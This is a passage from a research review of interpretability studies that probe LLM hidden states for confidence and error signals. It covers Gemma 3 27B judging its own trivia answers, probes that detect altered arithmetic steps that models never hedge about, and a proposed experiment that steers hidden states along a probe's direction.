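Abstention and stated confidence may also depend on different signals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering at the last token of the answer changed a model's stated confidence. Steering at the last token before the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues changed how often the model abstained, had no effect on stated confidence. This is consistent with the model having one signal while it chooses an answer and another once the answer is in its context. A probe at one position might then find a signal that affects whether the model answers but not the confidence it states.

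### Checking an answer and changing it

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions. It then received each question again with its own answer, judged the answer correct or incorrect with a "Y" or an "N", and gave a second answer. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

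The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the instruction to check it. The probe predicted the verdict of that check with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of other measures, which included stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564.

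That last control rules out the length and vocabulary cues that explain some other probes' success. But it is limited, because counts of individual words can't show whether an answer fits its question. A classifier that read the question and answer together, without access to Gemma, would be a stronger test.

The probe learned to predict the model's own verdict, not whether the answer was right. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of that verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. It is therefore more likely than a correctness probe to be reading something from the model, but we can infer little about correctness probes from its high AUROC.

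To test whether the verdict depends on the line break, the researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages over other questions, which almost abolished Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the lost ability, and restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of it. Restoring the positions one and nine tokens after the line break recovered nothing, although probes could decode the verdict there too. The experiment therefore shows that probes can decode information that predicts a model's behaviour without affecting it.

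Replacing the line break's hidden state with an average, while leaving the answer intact, had no effect. Replacing the last answer token's hidden state in the same way did serious damage in the early and middle layers. Around layer 27, replacing both did more damage than replacing the answer token's alone, so the two positions seem to carry some of the same information.

These experiments swap whole hidden states, which contain much more than an evaluation. The line break comes after the answer, so its hidden state may record what the answer was. Restoring that state could simply give the later layers the answer's identity, from which they could compute the evaluation. The researchers regard the line break as a cleaner location than the answer token because it isn't part of the answer, but separating the evaluation from the answer's identity would require changing one direction in the hidden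 state without changing the rest.

When asked for a second answer, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had labelled "N" and 27% of those it had labelled "Y". The prompt for the second answer included the verdict, however, so Gemma could have been following the written label. Among the wrong answers labelled "Y", which all had the same visible verdict, a probe at the line break predicted with an AUROC of 0.867 which ones Gemma would change, while the other measures reached 0.556. The hidden state therefore contains information related to revision beyond the written "Y", though the experiment doesn't show that this information causes the revision.

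### An error signal that doesn't reach the output

Sometimes a probe finds a strong sign of error that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small open models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions they changed the result of an earlier step, for example by adding one or multiplying by ten, and let the model continue.

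A linear probe could tell altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested (one was another of the five with extended reasoning switched on). When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had not merely memorised the kinds of error. But the four models without extended reasoning each gave 258 responses and never hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only the highest and lowest values, and answers with the highest score were wrong about as often as answers with the lowest.

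Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying. The probe found information that the models didn't express, but "knowing" suggests that the models had recognized the error. A wrong number also breaks the pattern of the text, and a probe could detect that break even if the model hadn't evaluated anything. The researchers claim only that the signal is decodable. When they had a model recompute the altered step, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly.

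They also report that the same probe could not predict which altered problems would end in a wrong answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. This is less surprising given that they had trained the probe to detect altered steps and every problem in this comparison contained one. A perfect detector would give them all a high score. A probe trained on the final grades might have done better. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems, which leaves few cases where an altered step could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

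If a model never hedges, the lack of hedging doesn't show whether it has no confidence state or has one that training disconnected from its wording. The abstention experiments suggest that the same model might respond to the signal if the prompt gave it a reason to decline.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies moves hidden states along the direction of a correctness probe and measures whether the model becomes more or less cautious. Teplica and colleagues' probe estimates correctness, but they changed only the components that feed into it. The abstention study steered the model, but along a different direction. In the earlier work on known questions, Simhi and colleagues used a vector that pointed from wrong answers towards right ones, but they reported how many errors it corrected rather than any change in caution.

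The intervention itself is simple. If the probe's sum for a question is z = **w**·**h** + b, and z* is the sum that would give the desired score, the smallest change to the hidden state that produces it is

**h**′ = **h** + (z* − z) **w** / ‖**w**‖²

where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. To lower the score from 0.7 to 0.3, z has to fall by 1.69. Everything in the hidden state at right angles to **w** stays the same.

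Such an experiment could distinguish two cases that no measure of a probe's capacity can distinguish. In the earlier example with three cues, a question with none of them has a score of 0.88. Lowering the score to 0.5 adds 0.71 to the rare-name entry and 0.47 to each of the other two entries, in proportion to their weights. If the model uses the entries only for their separate purposes, it will look up the name differently, become more likely to produce a number and attend to the wrong part of the question. These changes may alter its answer, but they should not make it hedge.

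Now suppose the model has computed the total itself and stored it in a fourth entry, and the probe puts all its weight there. Lowering the score by the same amount then changes only that entry. If later layers use it as confidence, the model will hedge or abstain more often but still give the same answer when it has to give one. Real probes will often fall between these cases, because the usual penalty on large weights spreads the weight over every entry that helps. Repeating the test with the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers would therefore be useful, since that difference can point in quite a different direction from the probe's weights.

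The choice of random directions also matters. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, real hidden states hardly vary along most directions, and moving a hidden state along one of them may barely change the model's output. A larger effect from moving it along **w** would then be weak evidence that the model uses **w**. A better control would take the difference between the hidden states of two randomly chosen questions, remove the part that lies along **w**, and scale the rest to the same length as the real intervention. This would disturb the model by a realistic amount without changing the probe's score.

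The probe should learn from questions that the model had to answer, so that the option to abstain can't influence its direction. The test should then measure whether the model hedges in free text, chooses a numbered option to abstain, and revises an earlier answer. A direction that only makes the phrase "I don't know" more likely would affect hedging but probably not the other two behaviours. A confidence state should affect more than one, with lower scores making the model more cautious and higher scores making it less so. The researchers would also have to pick a model and a prompt that produce some caution to begin with.

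If only changes along the probe's direction made the model more cautious, and its answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence for premise 6. A lack of effect would be harder to interpret. Gemma's verdicts held up without the line break's hidden state because the answer token carried similar information, and a confidence signal could have copies too. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 36 directions before linear probes could no longer find the start of a phrase, so changing a single direction may leave most of the signal in place. Researchers would have to change every copy they could find, at several layers and positions, before concluding that the model doesn't use the signal.
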